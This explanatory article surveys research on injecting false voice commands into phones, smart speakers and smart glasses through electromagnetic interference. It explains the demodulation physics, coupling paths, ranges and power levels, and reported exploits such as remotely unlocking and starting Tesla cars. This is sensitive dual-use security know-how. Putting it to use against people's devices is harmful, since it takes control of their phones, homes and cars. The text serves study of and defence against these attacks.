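# Injecting Voice Commands into Phones and Smart Speakers through Electrical Interference

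## How a phone turns sound into a command

A voice assistant is software that acts on spoken commands. The best-known examples are Siri, Google Assistant, Gemini and Alexa, which can place calls, send messages, open web pages, change settings and turn house lights on or off. Each receives a stream of numbers from a microphone circuit, not sound itself, and treats those numbers as a record of what someone nearby has said.

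Voice command injection by electrical interference puts false speech into that circuit. Radio waves, a charger, a cable or a wireless charging pad can create small stray voltages inside a phone. If those voltages end up varying as a voice does, the phone produces much the same numbers as it would for a spoken command, even though the room is silent. Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) made this a research subject in *Ghost Talk*, where they put music and speech into webcams and a Bluetooth headset from up to a metre or two away. In *Remote and Silent Voice Command Injection on a Smartphone through Conducted IEMI*, Lopes Esteves and Kasmi (2018), of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, sent commands to a charging smartphone through the electricity supply. They had published a first version, which worked by radio, three years earlier.

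These are laboratory results. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen knew of no openly reported attack outside a lab when they surveyed the field in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2020). The extent of the threat outside the lab depends on the hardware and on how much an assistant will do for an unidentified voice. Assessing either factor starts with the path a command takes through the phone.

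### From air pressure to numbers

When somebody says "Hey Siri, call home" to a phone, the voice makes the air pressure at the microphone rise and fall, mostly at rates below 4,000 cycles a second (Abdullah, Musolino and Crovetti, 2025, *Detection and Suppression of Intentional EMI Attacks to Smart Speakers*). That paper is about smart speakers, but a phone processes sound in the same stages.

The first is the transducer, the part of the microphone that turns air pressure into an electrical signal. It is commonly a microelectromechanical system (MEMS), a tiny structure on a chip, often a diaphragm, whose movement produces a matching electrical signal. The signal then goes to a preamplifier, according to *MetaGuardian* (2025), a paper on protecting voice assistants with sound-shaping materials. The signal reaching the preamplifier is very small. Abdullah and colleagues put it at millivolts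 to tens of millivolts, and Foo Kune and colleagues at about one millivolt. An AA battery, by comparison, supplies about 1,500 millivolts.

A signal that weak is no use to the later circuits, so a conditioning amplifier raises it to the range of volts. A low-pass filter lets slow variations such as speech through and holds back faster ones. The next stage measures the voltage only at intervals, so without the filter, a variation too fast for those intervals would be recorded as a slower one that was not in the signal.

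Published diagrams differ on where the filter sits. Abdullah and colleagues draw it before the amplifier. Foo Kune and colleagues draw it after, and add that consumer devices tended to have no filter. A filter after the amplifier removes the radio-frequency part of any interference but passes any speech-like signal the amplifier has already produced from it. A filter before the amplifier can stop interference that comes in on the microphone side, but not interference that enters the wiring after the filter.

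Next comes the analog-to-digital converter, or ADC, which turns the amplified voltage into numbers. It samples the voltage at a fixed interval, compares each sample with a reference voltage and puts out a whole number. In the notation of Abdullah and colleagues, sample number *k* is

*y*[*k*] = *v*(*kT*) × 2^*N* / *V*ref

where *v* is the amplified voltage, *T* the time between samples, *N* the number of bits in the converter and *V*ref the reference voltage. With 16 bits and a reference of 2 volts, for instance, a reading of half a volt becomes 16,384.

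The remaining steps happen in software. A wake-word detector checks the incoming numbers for the phrase that starts the assistant, such as "Hey Siri". After a match, a speech recogniser turns the words that follow into text, either on the phone or on the company's servers, and the assistant matches the text to an action. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi sort the actions into communication (calls, messages, email), information (web browsing) and local control of the device (opening apps, changing settings). They expected the list of sensitive actions to keep growing because makers of assistants were competing on convenience.

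### Why the small signal is the exposed one

Interference does not have to replace the microphone's signal. It only has to add to it. If *s* is the voltage that comes from real sound, *e* the voltage that interference contributes at the amplifier's input, and *A* the factor by which the amplifier enlarges its input, then the output is roughly

*v* = *A* × (*s* + *e*)

Both parts grow by the same factor. Take an amplifier that enlarges 500 times, real speech of 1 millivolt and a false audio signal of 3 millivolts. The output then contains half a volt of real speech and one and a half volts of false speech, and the false speech dominates. Let the same 3 millivolts arrive after the amplifier and they sit beside half a volt of real signal, where they amount to less than one per cent of it. (The example skips a step. Interference usually arrives as a fast oscillation, and something in the circuit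 must first recover the slower audio from it, which engineers call demodulation.)

Abdullah and colleagues consider what interference could achieve at each point in the chain. At the transducer, the real signal is tiny, so interference can easily rival it, but the transducer is close to linear (its output stays proportional to its input), and a linear part does not demodulate anything. At the amplifier's input, the real signal is still tiny, and the transistors are nonlinear enough to demodulate the interference. Some demodulation can also happen at the ADC's input, but by then the real signal has reached volts and swamps the result. After the ADC, the lines carry only ones and zeros.

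Those digital lines resist interference because the processor only has to tell a high voltage from a low one. In an example from Foo Kune and colleagues, a processor that runs on 2 volts reads anything above 1 volt as a one and anything below it as a zero, so a stray voltage of a few millivolts changes neither reading. Interference typically needs several volts to corrupt digital logic, but a few millivolts in the right place are enough to forge an analog signal. Induced voltages can be far larger than that. Abdullah and colleagues cite a test in which a radiated field produced several hundred millivolts of radio-frequency voltage in a microphone circuit, although only part of such a voltage turns into audio.

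The argument holds best where the weak signal has to travel along a wire or a track on a circuit board. In many current microphones it has little distance to travel, because the transducer and its electronics share one small package. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of hardware weaknesses in sensors, report that ordinary interference rarely succeeds against MEMS sensors. They suppose that structures a few thousandths of a millimetre across are too small to pick up radio waves of ordinary length. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen left open whether electromagnetic injection works at all against a chip that holds the sensor, the converter and the processor together, and Lopes Esteves and Kasmi wanted more work on microphones with a digital output. Abdullah and colleagues, however, count the silicon and the frame of the chip's package among the ways interference can get in, though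 they tested a purpose-built prototype and no commercial speaker. The risk therefore depends a good deal on the model of phone, and a result from one model can't be assumed to hold for another without a test.

### Why the numbers do not reveal their origin

The converter records only the sum *s* + *e*. Four millivolts of sound with no interference therefore gives the same number as one millivolt of sound with three of interference. The wake-word detector and the speech recogniser receive only these numbers, so they cannot tell from any one reading how much of it came from sound and how much from interference.

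Encrypting the link between a microphone chip and a processor does not prevent this attack. Encryption can prove that a digital message left a certain chip and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the voltage behind the message began as sound, so the link would deliver a false command intact. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

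The weakness comes as much from design habits as from physics. Programmers routinely check data that arrives over a network but question sensor readings much less often. Denis Foo Kune told the trade publication Interference Technology that analog devices "generally trust what they receive from their sensors". A plain recording from one microphone isn't labelled with its source, so several proposed defences check a second sensor or look for traces that the interference leaves over a longer stretch of signal.

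### How interference gets in

Electromagnetic interference (EMI) is unwanted voltage or current in a circuit, caused by electric, magnetic or radio fields or carried in along a wire. Lightning, power lines, car ignitions and light dimmers all produce it. Interference from a mobile phone used to make nearby computer loudspeakers buzz just before a call came in.

The buzz that a mobile phone can cause in a nearby speaker involves nearly everything that matters for voice injection. A phone on a GSM network, the second-generation mobile standard, transmits about 217 short bursts a second. *Audio Rectification and TDMA/GSM EMI*, from In Compliance Magazine, describes a bench test in which an engineer put such a phone beside the power and audio cables of a computer speaker. The cables acted as antennas, picking up the signal. The radio wave's frequency is much too high to hear, but nonlinear parts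 in the speaker's electronics responded to the rise and fall of the bursts, producing an audible note at 217 pulses a second. A ferrite core around the cable, which impedes high-frequency current, clearly reduced the noise. *Electromagnetic Interference*, AV Artifact Atlas' guide for people who restore recordings, links the buzz mainly to first- and second-generation phone systems, so younger readers may never have heard it.

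The GSM phone's interference follows a regular pulse, and the note it produces in the speakers is accidental. In voice injection, someone deliberately makes the interference follow the shape of speech. Intentional electromagnetic interference, or IEMI, is the general term for interference produced to disturb or control a device. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a study of interference with the laser rangefinders on cars, quotes the International Electrotechnical Commission's official definition, which begins "intentional malicious generation of electromagnetic energy" and requires a terrorist or criminal purpose. Taken literally, that would exclude every experiment in this field. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen avoid the term because engineers often use it for powerful transmissions that disrupt or destroy equipment, whereas voice injection leaves the phone in working order. They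 prefer "signal injection", which means making a sensor circuit output a measurement of something that did not happen.

Ordinary electromagnetic compatibility tests, which check that products neither cause undue interference nor suffer from it, give limited protection. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi point out that these tests are designed for accidental disturbances. Xiao and colleagues add that they cover only certain frequency ranges, and an attacker can work outside them.

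Coupling is the way interference gets from its source into a circuit, and it has two main routes. Radiated interference travels through the air and needs no contact with the phone. Jin and colleagues include changing magnetic and electric fields in this category along with radio waves, so interference from a wireless charging pad counts as radiated even though the phone rests on the pad. Conducted interference travels along wires, such as the mains or a charging cable.

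A real path can use both. In Lopes Esteves and Kasmi's charging experiments, interference came down the cable to the phone's charging port and then crossed to the microphone circuit next to it on the same board. The researchers thought that it either jumped the gap between neighbouring conductors or passed through power and ground connections that both circuits share, but they did not establish which.

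### Terms and titles that cause confusion

Engineers also distinguish "front-door" from "back-door" coupling. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen explain that front-door coupling enters through equipment meant to communicate with the outside world, while back-door coupling enters through gaps in shielding or wiring that nobody intended as an antenna. This distinction is separate from the one between radiated and conducted coupling. Foo Kune and colleagues sent their signals through the air and call the route back-door because conductors inside the device picked them up.

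Authors use "front-door" and "back-door" differently. *Phenomenology of microwave coupling. Part I*, a technical report from research on microwave weapons, uses back-door coupling for energy that enters a hollow, cavity-like object. *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (2025), which deals with wearable muscle sensors, defines the front door as a designed port such as an antenna, and counts cables and seams as back doors. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi class a radio signal that enters through a headset cable as front-door because the cable can act as the phone's radio antenna, and they reserve back-door for the charging route. The same headset cable could therefore count as either, so it is safer to compare physical routes.

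Two of the central papers also have nearly the same name. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune and colleagues, 2013) covers radiated interference with microphones and heart implants, while *GhostTalk* (Wang, Guo and Yan, 2022) covers altered charging cables for smartphones. The papers come from different teams and use different methods. The later paper's abstract adds to the confusion by once printing its own name as two words.

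### The two things an attack needs

Lopes Esteves and Kasmi describe the attack as having two stages, which can fail independently. In the first, electrical stage, a false signal must appear at the phone's audio input and resemble speech closely enough for a recogniser to make out the words. The second stage concerns permissions, and requires an assistant that is running, interprets the false signal as a command and is allowed to carry it out.

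Experiments differ in how much of this process they test. Foo Kune and colleagues mostly tested the first stage, by checking whether a person or a music-recognition service could identify the injected audio. They did not use a voice assistant. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi counted a trial as a success only if the phone executed the command. However, they had set the assistant to listen at all times and connected the phone to the internet, so their trials show what happens under favourable settings but don't measure how often owners use those settings.

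On the phones that Lopes Esteves and Kasmi described, an owner could start the assistant by hand, let it listen when the phone was unlocked or charging, or let it listen even when the phone was locked. Some makers blocked the most sensitive commands, such as placing a call, until the user unlocked the phone or, where the maker offered speaker verification, until the phone recognised the voice that spoke the wake word. With the assistant switched off, the same interference could still put false speech into a recording or a phone call, but it would not trigger a command.

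## How interference becomes false sound inside the circuit

Speech stays mostly below 4,000 cycles a second. The radio interference that researchers have aimed at microphones oscillates at millions of cycles a second or more, too fast for an audio amplifier to reproduce. However, the amplifier converts a small part of it into a slowly varying voltage. If an attacker makes the strength of the interference rise and fall with a voice, that voltage is a rough copy of the voice.

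### Why a fast wave leaves speech behind

Modulation varies a high-frequency wave, called a carrier, so that it carries a slower signal such as speech. In amplitude modulation, which AM radio uses, the height of the carrier's swings follows the sound. Each swing goes as far down as up, so the swings cancel out over any period long enough to hear. A perfectly linear amplifier enlarges both directions by the same factor, so they still cancel.

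Real amplifiers respond slightly unequally to upward and downward swings in a signal. If the output rises a little more than it falls, the swings no longer cancel, and taller swings leave a larger remainder. Because the height of the swings carries the sound, the remainder rises and falls with it. AM radios are designed to use this effect to recover audio, but it is unintended in an audio amplifier.

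Foo Kune and colleagues describe the accident with the simplest formula that allows for it:

output = *a*·*v* + *b*·*v*²

Here *v* is the voltage at the amplifier's input and *a* is the ordinary gain, which the earlier formula called *A*. The number *b* describes how far the amplifier departs from a straight line. Now let the interference be a carrier modulated by one steady tone:

*v* = *A*(1 + *m* cos *ωt*) cos *Ωt*

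*A* is now the size of the carrier when it reaches the amplifier, *Ω* is the carrier's fast rate of oscillation, and *ω* is the slow rate of the tone. The depth of the modulation, *m*, ranges from 0 (the tone leaves the carrier unchanged) to 1 (the carrier shrinks to nothing at its lowest point).

The *a*·*v* part of the output stays near the carrier's rate, where it is inaudible. The *b*·*v*² part contains cos² *Ωt*, which equals ½ + ½ cos 2*Ωt*. Half of it is a constant and the other half oscillates twice as fast as the carrier. Drop the fast half, as the slow amplifier does, and this much of *v*² is left:

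½*A*²(1 + *m*²/2) + *A*²*m* cos *ωt* + ¼*A*²*m*² cos 2*ωt*

Each term is multiplied by *b* in the output. The first is a constant, which makes no sound. The second, with amplitude *A*²*m*, is the tone that modulated the carrier. The third, with amplitude *A*²*m*²/4, is a harmonic at twice that tone's frequency.

For a carrier of 20 millivolts and *m* = 0.5, *A*² is 400. Before multiplying by *b*, the constant is 225, the speech term is 200 and the harmonic is 25, one eighth of the speech term. In general, the ratio of the harmonic to the speech term is *m*/4, whatever the amplifier or the strength of the interference, so the harmonic is a trace that detectors can look for.

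Neither Foo Kune and colleagues nor Abdullah and colleagues keep the harmonic in their final formulas. Abdullah and colleagues list it with the high-frequency products that the amplifier filters out, but the harmonic of a 500-cycle tone lies at 1,000 cycles, in the middle of the speech range. A voice contains many tones at once, and squaring them also produces their sums and differences. For example, tones at 300 and 400 cycles produce harmonics at 600 and 800, a sum at 700 and a difference at 100. Natural voices also have harmonics, so one harmonic does not prove that a signal was injected. A detector has to find a pattern that squaring explains better than natural speech does.

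Real sound in the room changes this account little. If *s* is the microphone's own signal, the amplifier squares *s* + *v* and gets *s*² + 2*sv* + *v*². Only *v*² produces the false speech, because 2*sv* stays near the carrier's frequency and disappears with the carrier, and *s*² is the slight distortion that any amplifier adds to any sound.

### What the square law offers a defender

The speech term depends on the square of *A*, so cutting the interference tenfold, from 20 millivolts to 2, cuts the false sound a hundredfold, from 200 to 2. Real speech passes through the *a*·*v* part and is not weakened, as long as whatever reduces the interference doesn't affect the microphone's signal. Shields and filters work by reducing *A*. Other proposed defences cancel the false sound afterwards, as Abdullah and colleagues do with a pair of amplifiers, or only detect an attack.

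*RFI Rectification Concepts* (2009), an Analog Devices tutorial for circuit designers, gives the same rule for two families of transistor. (RFI is radio-frequency interference, and rectification is the lopsided response described above.) In its example, reducing the interference from 10 millivolts to 5 cuts the resulting error to a quarter. In open space, doubling the distance from the transmitter halves the voltage that a radio wave induces in a conductor, so the false sound also drops to a quarter.

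Weak interference has very little effect. An Analog Devices tutorial describes tests in which engineers fed a 20-millivolt high-frequency signal, measured from peak to trough, into a range of amplifiers. Some showed no effect. In the others it describes, the error was equivalent to less than 0.01 millivolts at the input, under 1 per cent of a typical 1-millivolt microphone signal. This figure is only a rough guide to phones, because the tests used precision amplifiers rather than phone chips, and a steady signal that carried no speech.

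A steady carrier produces only the constant term, which is easy to measure. To find an amplifier's electromagnetic interference rejection ratio, a tester feeds a high-frequency wave straight into the amplifier and records the shift in its steady offset voltage (Texas Instruments, 2024). Because the same *b* governs both this shift and the false speech, a designer can use this rating to compare amplifiers for this weakness before building a microphone circuit around one.

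### Why the amplifier's input matters most

Abdullah and colleagues judge the amplifier's input to be the critical entry point for interference, because it is the only one where *b* is large enough to have an effect while the real signal is still weak enough to be drowned out. At the transducer, *b* is close to zero, and by the ADC, the amplifier has already raised the real signal to volts.

The amplifier's *b* comes from its first stage, in which two transistors share one supply of current and divide it according to the difference between their inputs. The shared current is steady at audio frequencies, but at radio frequencies stray capacitance lets the interference disturb both the current and the difference. The output depends on the product of the two, and because both disturbances come from the same wave, their product behaves like the square of that wave.

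"Amplifier input" refers to a point in the circuit, not on the outside of the phone. Analog Devices warns that interference can also enter an amplifier through its output or power-supply pins. For example, a long cable on the output can act as an antenna, and the interference it picks up can leak back to the input.

### False audio over the air

In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune and colleagues tested the idea on a webcam, a Bluetooth headset and a small wireless sensor board. They treated the webcam as a black box, opened the headset to measure the path from microphone to amplifier, and had the manufacturer's circuit diagram for the sensor board. They sent each device a plain tone to see whether it responded, then a clip of music.

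The webcam recorded the music from an 80-milliwatt transmitter within 20 centimetres, and from about a metre away when the researchers used a better antenna. The headset recorded it at 10 centimetres from a 20-milliwatt transmitter. The music-recognition service Shazam identified the clip from both recordings. The sensor board recorded a recognisable version at less than a metre, but Shazam could not identify it, perhaps because the board's crude audio encoding changed the pitch and speed. The researchers had also lengthened the wires to the board's microphone to suit their equipment, so this result is weak evidence about an unmodified board.

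Foo Kune and colleagues report a range of 1 to 2 metres for audio, at under 100 milliwatts. The tests they describe in detail took place at about a metre or less, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen list the range as up to 1 metre in their survey. Foo Kune and colleagues also calculated that similar power could reach more than 10 metres, but they did not test the audio attack at that distance. For the calculation, they assumed that the victim's circuit had what they call an extremely low antenna gain, but the value they used is practically that of an ideal antenna that receives equally well from all directions. A circuit that wasn't designed to receive radio may perform much worse.

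The injected signal was of good quality. It averaged 0.72 across the headset and two webcams on the Speech Transmission Index, a standard score from 0 to 1 that predicts how intelligible speech will be from its strength above the noise in eight frequency bands. Ordinary sound played to the same devices averaged 0.69. Foo Kune and colleagues suggest that injection did slightly better, especially at low frequencies, because it bypasses the microphone's mechanical limits. But the ordinary sound came from a laptop's loudspeakers, and small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly, which may explain part of the gap.

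A false signal also has to compete with any real sound. When the researchers played one tone aloud and injected another, the injected tone became the stronger of the two as they raised its power. Many devices have automatic gain control, which lowers the amplification when the input is loud, so a strong injected signal also makes the real sound quieter. If both signals are loud, the amplifier overloads and produces distortion instead of a believable voice.

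Foo Kune and colleagues then tried live calls. They entered a credit card number and postcode into a bank's automated telephone service by injecting the keypad tones. Injected music drowned out someone speaking on an internet call. In another test, the person at the other end clearly heard a recorded reading of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", with the real caller still audible as background noise. The bank's system is the closest in the paper to a voice assistant because it acted on false sound, but keypad tones are much easier for a machine to recognise than words.

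### A way to measure resistance

*Ghost Talk* showed that injection works on some devices but gave designers no common scale for comparing them. Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019) proposed one in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*. They divide a device into two parts. The first, which differs with every design, is everything that shapes the interference on its way in, such as wires and board layout. The second is the ADC, together with any amplifier or filter that also handles the real signal. The attacker in their model may use any equipment and is limited only in peak voltage.

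They distinguish three degrees of success:

- In an existential injection, the attacker disturbs the readings without controlling them.
- In a selective injection, the attacker makes one chosen waveform appear.
- In a universal injection, the attacker can make any waveform appear that the converter is able to represent.

The levels of security are named in the opposite order. A device with universal security resists even a disturbance, whereas existential security only means that there is at least one waveform the attacker cannot inject. The researchers borrowed these names from work on forged digital signatures.

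Every sensor has some noise and rounding error, so the definitions are statistical. A device is universally secure at level *ε*, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, if for every signal the attacker may send

Pr[*E* ≥ *Q* + *N*⁻¹((1 + *ε*)/2)] ≤ (1 + *ε*)/2

*E* is the gap between the true sensor value and the recorded one, *Q* is the largest rounding error, and *N*⁻¹(*p*) is the size that noise stays within with probability *p*. With *ε* = 0.8, for instance, the device fails if more than 90 per cent of readings have an error larger than *Q* plus the noise level that 90 per cent of readings stay within. The test for selective security is similar, but uses the gap between the recording and the waveform the attacker wanted to add. In both cases, the attack succeeds when *ε* is below a critical threshold, and a threshold closer to 1 means a better attack.

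Giechaskiel and colleagues tried this out on one smartphone. They fed a modulated tone into its headphone socket by wire, once under conditions that gave a clean result and once under conditions that gave a distorted one. The average thresholds were:

| Aim of the injection | Clean | Distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Disturb the recording | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Reproduce the waveform of an earlier injection | 0.98 | 0.95 |
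| Produce a pure tone | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Produce the exponential of a pure tone | 0.75 | 0.34 |

The phone distorted the tone in nearly the same way each time, so an attacker could predict the distortion. The last row is consistent with the square law. The exponential of a tone contains a harmonic about 24 per cent as strong as the tone, and the square law gives 25 per cent at *m* = 1. The clean recording fitted the exponential better than it fitted a pure tone, as expected if it contained the harmonic that the earlier papers' final formulas omit.

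Next they injected "OK Google, turn on the flashlight" ten times at each of 26 carrier frequencies. The wake word worked every time. The phone carried out the full command at 23 of the 26 frequencies, and at 25 with a stronger signal. The interference may have cut off the phone's Wi-Fi at the remaining frequency. Five other commands, including calling a contact and switching on airplane mode, gave the same results.

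These success rates are high, but the researchers used a wire to carry the interference into the phone's microphone circuit, which is the hardest part of an attack. The experiment shows how a phone responds to interference already in that circuit, but not the distance or power needed to get it there. The researchers also classify the commands as universal injection, which they define as covering every waveform the converter can represent. Six spoken commands show that the phone accepts false speech, but they don't show that an attacker can produce every such waveform.

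The thresholds are also a poor guide to whether a command will work. The clean recording scored over 0.98 out of 1 on a simpler measure of similarity to a pure tone, but its threshold was only 0.56 because the phone's noise was so low that even small deviations counted as failures. Speech recognisers tolerate much larger deviations. Giechaskiel and colleagues call this tolerance a "deliberate, permissive design decision", since an assistant has to understand people in noisy rooms. Designers still have to test the recogniser to find out whether a phone will act on false speech.

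The same team then fed signals directly into six ADCs from four manufacturers. The converters covered three designs and sampled at rates from about 20 to 3 million times a second. All six could demodulate the interference, even at carrier frequencies several times higher than their input filters should have let through. Three did so only after very fine adjustment of the carrier, which a distant attacker may be unable to manage. The signal also had to be strong enough to stand out from the noise without overloading the converter.

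Abdullah and colleagues treat interference at the ADC as negligible, but they compare it with amplified speech. Giechaskiel and colleagues tested the converters with no sensor signal to compete with the interference, so the two findings are compatible. A silent room is closer to the conditions in Giechaskiel's tests, although a false signal at the ADC would still have to be large on a scale of volts before a recogniser could use it. Putting an amplifier in front of one converter reduced the power needed and widened the range of frequencies that worked, which supports the view that the amplifier is the weaker point. All six converters tested were general-purpose models, not the audio chips found in phones.

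### Where the simple model falls short

The square law is an approximation. A fuller formula adds terms in *v*³, *v*⁴ and so on, which grow faster than the square as the interference gets stronger. The cubic term produces no low-frequency signal from the carrier alone, because the upward and downward swings cancel, but it can make real speech louder or softer as the strength of the interference changes. The fourth-power term does produce a low-frequency signal, with further harmonics. Giechaskiel and colleagues found that the square law mostly held on their smartphone at moderate levels. At the lowest level, weakly modulated signals produced almost no output, although the law predicts a small one. At the highest levels, the recording clipped and its similarity to the intended tone fell, in one case below 0.3. A defender therefore cannot count on the full hundredfold gain when the interference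 is strong enough to overload the amplifier.

The model also takes *A*, the voltage that reaches the amplifier, as given and does not predict how large it will be. That voltage depends on frequency because conductors resonate, picking up some frequencies far better than others. In *Ghost Talk*, the length of the path from microphone to amplifier predicted the most sensitive frequency well for the headset but badly for the sensor board. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen note that pickup also depends on the direction of the wave and the parts connected at each end of a track. Two boards with the same area and components can respond differently if the components are arranged differently.

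*b* varies just as much. Analog Devices compares two kinds of transistor at the same current and finds one about 1,500 times more sensitive than the other. It also finds that amplifiers that draw little current tend to be more susceptible, which is a drawback for battery-powered devices. Abdullah and colleagues fed identical interference to two off-the-shelf amplifiers in their prototype. One produced false commands about twice as strong as the other's, and the recogniser accepted 88 per cent of them, compared with 61 per cent from the weaker one.

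Nonlinear audio hardware is still on sale. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) reports that interference aimed at two commercial microphones made them emit radio signals from which an eavesdropper up to about 30 centimetres away could recover the sound. Headphones leaked much more strongly because they run on 1 to 2 volts, while a microphone produces only 1 to 10 millivolts. The microphone's weak signal limits this leak, but it helps an attacker who is injecting commands.

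## Interference that arrives by radio

In 2013, Foo Kune and colleagues used radio signals to inject music and keypad tones into devices, but no voice assistant was involved. Two years later, Lopes Esteves and Kasmi reported in *Injection de commandes vocales sur ordiphone* that they had made phones obey voice commands sent by radio.

### The headset lead as an antenna

A phone with a built-in radio receiver uses the lead of a plugged-in headset as its aerial. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi reasoned that a lead that picks up broadcasts would also pick up an attacker's signal. The lead also connects the headset's microphone to the phone, so the interference arrives on a wire that carries a very weak audio signal to an amplifier.

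The researchers put phones, each with its original headset, into a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and gave them internet access. They first transmitted music by radio, and the phones recorded it. They then sent a wake word followed by commands. Some owners set the assistant to start only when they hold down a button on the headset. For those phones, the researchers found a second kind of radio signal that had the same electrical effect in the headset cable as pressing the button.

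The paper shows that the attack can work, but it gives neither a success rate nor the number of phones tested. It thanks Apple, Google and Samsung as the companies behind the tested devices, so the tests probably covered both iPhones and Android phones.

Lopes Esteves and Kasmi also needed a strong signal, with an electric field of 25 to 30 volts per metre around the phone, about the highest level that health guidelines recommend. In their 2018 paper, they put the required power at 40 watts for a phone 2 metres away and 200 watts for one at 4 metres. These figures roughly fit the rule that doubling the distance takes four times the power to keep the field constant. By the same rule, reaching a phone 10 metres away would take about 1,000 watts.

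These figures make a discreet attack difficult. The transmitter, with its amplifier, battery and antenna, filled a backpack. Anyone standing between the antenna and the phone would be exposed to a stronger field than the phone, about twice as strong at the halfway point. At a range of a few metres, an attack on a single phone is more plausible than the one Lopes Esteves and Kasmi imagined, in which every phone in an area calls premium-rate numbers. The attacker could, for example, make the phone dial the attacker's own number and then listen to the room.

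The need for a headset further limits the choice of victims. Unplugging it removes the antenna, and this is the first precaution the researchers recommend. A person wearing the headset may also hear the assistant reply. Wired headsets have become less common since 2015, as many phones no longer have a headphone socket. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi call the need for a headset and the power required "important limitations", and they later turned to the mains supply to get round both.

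### Speakers and phones with nothing plugged in

A smart speaker has no headset lead, so radio interference has to enter through the conductors inside its case. Xu, Hua and colleagues at Missouri University of Science and Technology demonstrated this in *Inaudible Attack on Smart Speakers With Intentional Electromagnetic Interference* (2021). They used no more than 2.5 watts and made devices carry out commands at distances from 20 centimetres to 2.5 metres, depending on the device and the antenna.

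Xu and colleagues used 2.5 watts rather than 40, but their antennas concentrated the power in one direction by a factor of about 30 to 160. In the middle of such a beam, 2.5 watts produces the same field as 80 to 400 watts spread evenly in all directions. The targets were also harder to reach than a phone with a headset. One smart speaker needed a field of about 40 volts per metre to recognise a command, and a phone needed about 125. Because power rises with the square of the field, the phone needed about 17 to 25 times as much power falling on it as the phones with headsets did in 2015.

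Xu and colleagues discuss only two smart speakers and one phone, all unnamed, and they based their recognition rates on ten attempts with each type of signal on each product. The attack reached 2.5 metres on one of the speakers, using a dish antenna that the researchers call "giant" and suggest an attacker could carry on a truck. At the maximum distance, they write, the devices could "barely recognize" the command, so the attack worked at 2.5 metres but not dependably.

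Two years later, members of the same laboratory looked again at how the interference gets in. In *Coupling Path Analysis for Smart Speaker Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, Fokkens, Xia and colleagues (2023) first fed a command by wire into the spot on the speaker's circuit board that the earlier paper had identified as the most sensitive, and the speaker recorded nothing. When they fed the command into the metal lid of the microphone, the recording was loud.

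The lid should stay at the same voltage as the board's ground, the zero level from which the circuit's other voltages are measured. At radio frequencies the connection between the two is imperfect, so interference can make the lid's voltage swing. Fokkens and colleagues think these swings leak into the microphone's amplifier, which is bad at rejecting fast disturbances on its power supply. The square law then turns them into an audio signal.

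This finding bears on the doubt about whether MEMS microphones can pick up radio waves at all. In this speaker, the microphone's lid acted as part of the antenna, and larger pieces of metal nearby strengthened the pickup. A second speaker, from another manufacturer, did not respond to the radio commands, and neither did the first once the researchers removed the metal near its microphone. After the researchers soldered metal rods to the microphone lids, both speakers responded, but only within 1 metre for the second and 40 centimetres for the first. A product's layout can therefore determine whether the attack works.

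Fokkens and colleagues also extended the range to 6 metres with 6.5 watts, partly by aiming at the speaker from a direction in which it picked up the signal well. That figure comes from one model of speaker and one filmed demonstration, in which the speaker woke up and told the time. The researchers don't report how many attempts they made. They give the earlier record as about 1.5 metres, but Xu and colleagues reported 2.5, so the new range is between 2.4 and 4 times the old one.

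Outside a laboratory, an attacker usually can't choose which way a speaker faces and may not be able to see it from the street. Both papers argue that radio passes through obstacles that would stop other silent attacks. Xu and colleagues mention windows, and Fokkens and colleagues mention walls, but neither paper reports a range measured through such an obstacle.

### A false touch instead of a false voice

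An attacker can inject false speech only when the microphone is switched on. Smart glasses, which have small loudspeakers and microphones in the frame and connect to a phone by Bluetooth, usually keep their microphones off to save power. The wearer starts Siri or Google Assistant by pressing or tapping the side of the frame. In their 2024 paper *From Virtual Touch to Tesla Command*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues used interference to imitate that touch.

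The frame of the glasses contains a capacitive touch sensor, a conductor that the circuit repeatedly charges and discharges. A nearby finger increases the charge the conductor can hold, so charging takes longer. When the charging time passes a threshold, the circuit registers a touch. Zhang and colleagues built a simple sensor and found that interference disturbed its voltage and changed the measured charging time. They suppose that much the same happens in the glasses, whose circuits they could not fully inspect.

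Interference can fake a touch much more easily than speech, which has to be intelligible. A touch sensor registers only whether its reading has crossed a threshold, so the interference just has to disturb the reading far enough and for long enough, which was 2 seconds on most of the glasses. Something close to what Giechaskiel and colleagues call an existential injection is enough. A touch also contains no voice for a phone to compare with its owner's, as some phones do with a spoken wake word.

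However, a touch can only start the assistant, not give it a command. Zhang and colleagues therefore played commands in computer-generated speech from a small loudspeaker next to the glasses. This made their attack audible, and they accept that people nearby might notice it.

Researchers tested five models of smart glasses from four makers. The interference could activate the assistant from a maximum distance of 10 to 21 centimetres, depending on the model. They tried four commands ten times each on every model, and 198 of the 200 attempts succeeded, typically in 5 to 10 seconds. In a further test with four artificial voices, male and female, with British and American accents, the assistants carried out 156 of 160 commands, so they evidently did not check who was speaking.

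The commands operated two Tesla cars through a locked phone. When Zhang and colleagues asked Siri in ordinary words to unlock the car, it required them to unlock the phone first, but the preset phrases in Shortcuts, Apple's automation app, worked without that step. So did commands through Google Assistant on Android phones whose owners had set up IFTTT, a service that links apps and devices. They could open the doors and, with the Android set-up, start the car remotely so that a thief could drive it away. Siri asked for confirmation before opening the front or rear trunk, but it accepted a "yes" from the loudspeaker.

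These success rates depend on several conditions. The glasses must be switched on, within Bluetooth range of the phone, and not being worn, because a wearer would hear the assistant answer. The phone must accept voice commands while locked, as iPhones do by default. In the researchers' main scenario, the driver leaves the glasses in a parked car and walks away. The attack has a range of only 10 to 21 centimetres, so it works from outside the car only if the glasses lie close to a window. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger equipment would reach further, but they did not test this.

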